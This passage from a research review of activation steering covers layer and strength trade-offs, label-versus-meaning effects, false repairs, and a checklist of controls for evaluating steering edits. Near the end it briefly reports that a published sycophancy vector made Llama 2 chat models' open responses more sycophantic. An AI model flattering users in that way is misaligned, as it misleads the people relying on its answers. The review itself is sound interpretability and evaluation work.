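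Some of this accuracy probably comes from the edit's strength alone. The size of the difference between the two passes indicates how strong the edit is, and very strong edits usually break the text whatever the concept. The forecast is still useful because a researcher can test many strengths by generating a few tokens for each. Fan and colleagues report that this finds nearly the best strength with a small fraction of the usual computation.

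### Where steering works and where it breaks the text

Changing a model's output language shows the trade-off in edit strength clearly, because software can identify the language of the text. *Steering the Language Axis* did this in seven models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. At each layer, the researcher found the principal component that best separated sentences in two languages, then moved activations along it by α times the average distance between the languages.

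He found such an axis at every layer, but steering along it worked much better in some layers than in others. In Qwen 3.5 2B, which has 24 layers, the best range of layers also depended on the languages.

| Change of language | Where steering worked best |
|---|---|
| English to Chinese | Layers 17–23 |
| Chinese to English | A much broader range |
| English to Spanish | Layers 5–7 and 17–21 |
| Spanish to English | Layers 12–17 |

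The range of layers where steering worked also varied between models. Steering from English to Chinese worked in the early and middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B and in several middle and later regions of Gemma 4 12B. In IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, it worked best towards the final layers.

*Steering the Language Axis* compares the room for error in choosing a layer and strength by giving the share of outputs, across all layers and strengths, that were mostly in the new language without heavy repetition.

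| Model | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 29% | 52% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 7% | 83% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 37% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 21% | 35% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 11% | 46% |

Steering into English may be easier because these models fall back on English when something disturbs them. In some of the larger Qwen models, random edits of the same length as the steering edit also shifted Chinese output towards English, so a successful shift into English is weaker evidence that the edit acted on language specifically. The evidence is stronger for steering into Chinese. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5 2B, a strong edit along the language axis made 99 per cent of the characters Chinese, compared with 3 per cent for a random edit of the same length.

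Strong edits near the end of the network caused repetition or other breakdowns in all 20 combinations of model and language change that the researcher tested at every layer. The breakdowns typically began about three-quarters of the way through the layers. In a 24-layer model that is around layer 18, which is inside the range where steering into Chinese worked best, so whether an edit there succeeds or ruins the text depends on its strength. Late edits may cause breakdowns because they make the same few words more likely at every step, with few layers left to adapt that effect to the context. The outputs were at most 40 tokens long, so the study would have missed loops that take longer to form.

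The cost of a high dose is clearest on 200 multiple-choice science questions, which Qwen 3.5 2B answered with and without steering into Chinese.

| Condition | Correct | Gave a valid answer | Reasoned in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| Asked to use Chinese | 86% | 99% | 71% |
| Moderate steering | 81% | 87% | 98% |
| Strong steering | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Strong steering was the best method when judged by language alone. Moderate steering lowered accuracy mostly because some responses contained no valid answer. Of the 174 responses that did contain one, 92.5 per cent were correct, though those questions may have been easier than the rest.

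Logit-based measures can miss the same damage. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at standard strengths failed on about a quarter of prompts. A strength of 8 almost always moved the logits as intended, but the text often became incoherent or strayed off topic. Choosing the strength separately for each token, as Finlayson and colleagues did, could avoid some of these failures.

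### When an edit follows the letter

Even a coherent response with the intended answer can be misleading about what an edit changed. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. To compute the steering vectors, they labelled the options A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. A vector from "taboo" towards "expected" might therefore encode a judgment about the behaviour, or only a preference for C over A.

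To find out, they kept each vector fixed and changed which letter stood for which meaning. They measured how much the edit favoured the target over the starting point, identifying both first by their original letters and then by their meanings. The figures are changes in log-probability, averaged over models and vectors, after subtracting the effect of random edits of the same length.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Shift by original letter | Shift by meaning |
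|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

With the original labels, the edit looked like a strong change in judgment. When the letters were assigned to different meanings, the edit still favoured the original letter, but the shift towards the intended meaning mostly disappeared and sometimes reversed. Replacing the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3 weakened the effect, but it carried over to the label in the same place in the sequence, so an edit that had favoured C now favoured Z or 3. When the researchers changed the order in which the options appeared, the edit followed the label's place in its sequence more than its position on the page. Qwen2.5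 7B was an exception in this larger test, as the edit followed the meaning more than the label's place in the sequence.

The preference for an index came from a small part of the vector. Gao and colleagues isolated the few directions that most affect the choice between option labels. The vector's component along these directions made up 15 per cent of its squared length but produced 96 per cent of the effect, while the rest produced 1 per cent. The effect fell by 98 per cent when they computed the vector from activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the options. But removing the index component didn't make the remaining vector follow the meaning any better.

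On another dataset, of actions rated as bad, okay or good, steering followed the meaning rather than the index under all five new labellings. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a difference between tasks, but they also steered in middle layers on this dataset and in later layers on the first. On the first dataset, vectors from halfway through the model also slightly favoured the meaning, so the choice of layer might explain the difference.

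#### A repair that only changed the label

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, describe a similar false success in reasoning. They asked Llama 3.2 1B whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model always answered "entailment", so it got every contradiction wrong, including when "Alice is married to Bob" came before "Alice is married to Alice".

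In one experiment, a steering vector was computed from the difference between activations on questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. Applying it only to questions whose correct answer was "contradiction" raised accuracy on them from 0 to 100 per cent. But a model that always answered "contradiction" would also score 100 per cent on these questions.

Yuan and Vlachos then applied the same edit to questions that the model already answered well. Accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent because the model wrongly answered "contradiction" to 298 of 500 questions. Adding a fixed amount to the logit of the intended label gave the same perfect score on the contradictions as the edit had. Steering only the final label also reproduced the whole gain, while steering only the reasoning before it had no benefit, so the edit had changed the model's answers without improving its reasoning.

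### What a convincing test includes

These failures suggest several checks, each aimed at a different way an edit can look successful.

| Check | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random directions of the same length | Any disturbance of this size has the effect |
| Coherence of each response | The behaviour changed because the text broke down |
| Re-labelled answers | The edit favours a letter or number |
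| A fixed bonus to the answer's logit | The edit only promotes one word |
| Held-out inputs | The settings suit only the examples used to choose them |
| Free text as well as multiple choice | The effect is limited to the options being scored |

Outperforming a random direction isn't enough to show what an edit changed. Most random directions barely affect the output, so an edit that merely makes the letter C more likely would easily pass this test. Sadeghi and Becker made the comparison fairer by scaling their directions to disturb neutral text equally. Huang also recommends testing with matched statements whose labels are reversed, which can reveal whether an edit responds to a sentence's form, and with paraphrases, which can reveal whether it depends on the wording.

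An evaluation needs to check behaviour and coherence in the same response, because separate averages don't show how often the two occur together. If 60 per cent of responses show the behaviour and 60 per cent are coherent, the share that do both could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a change in behaviour only when the same response is coherent.

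An edit can also weaken abilities that the target task doesn't test. Huang cites an edit to attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that raised the share of answers both true and informative from 30.5 to 42.3 per cent. The same edit raised the model's average prediction loss on web text from 2.16 to 2.41, which means the geometric mean of the probability the model gave the correct next token fell by about 22 per cent.

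Held-out inputs should differ from the training examples in more than wording. Gao and colleagues put all questions about the same behaviour in the same setting into either the training set or the test set. They also fixed the layer and strength before trying any new labels. The share of held-out prompts that moved the wrong way is worth reporting alongside the average, since Braun and colleagues found positive averages even though a third of prompts moved the wrong way.

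Multiple-choice results need confirmation in free text, because a steering vector can affect the two differently. Gao and colleagues tested published steering vectors on two Llama 2 chat models. Language models rated 918 open responses, and people checked a sample of the ratings. The refusal vector greatly increased the multiple-choice score but did not make the models refuse more in free text. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice score but made open responses clearly more sycophantic. The two tests used different doses, which may explain part of the mismatch.
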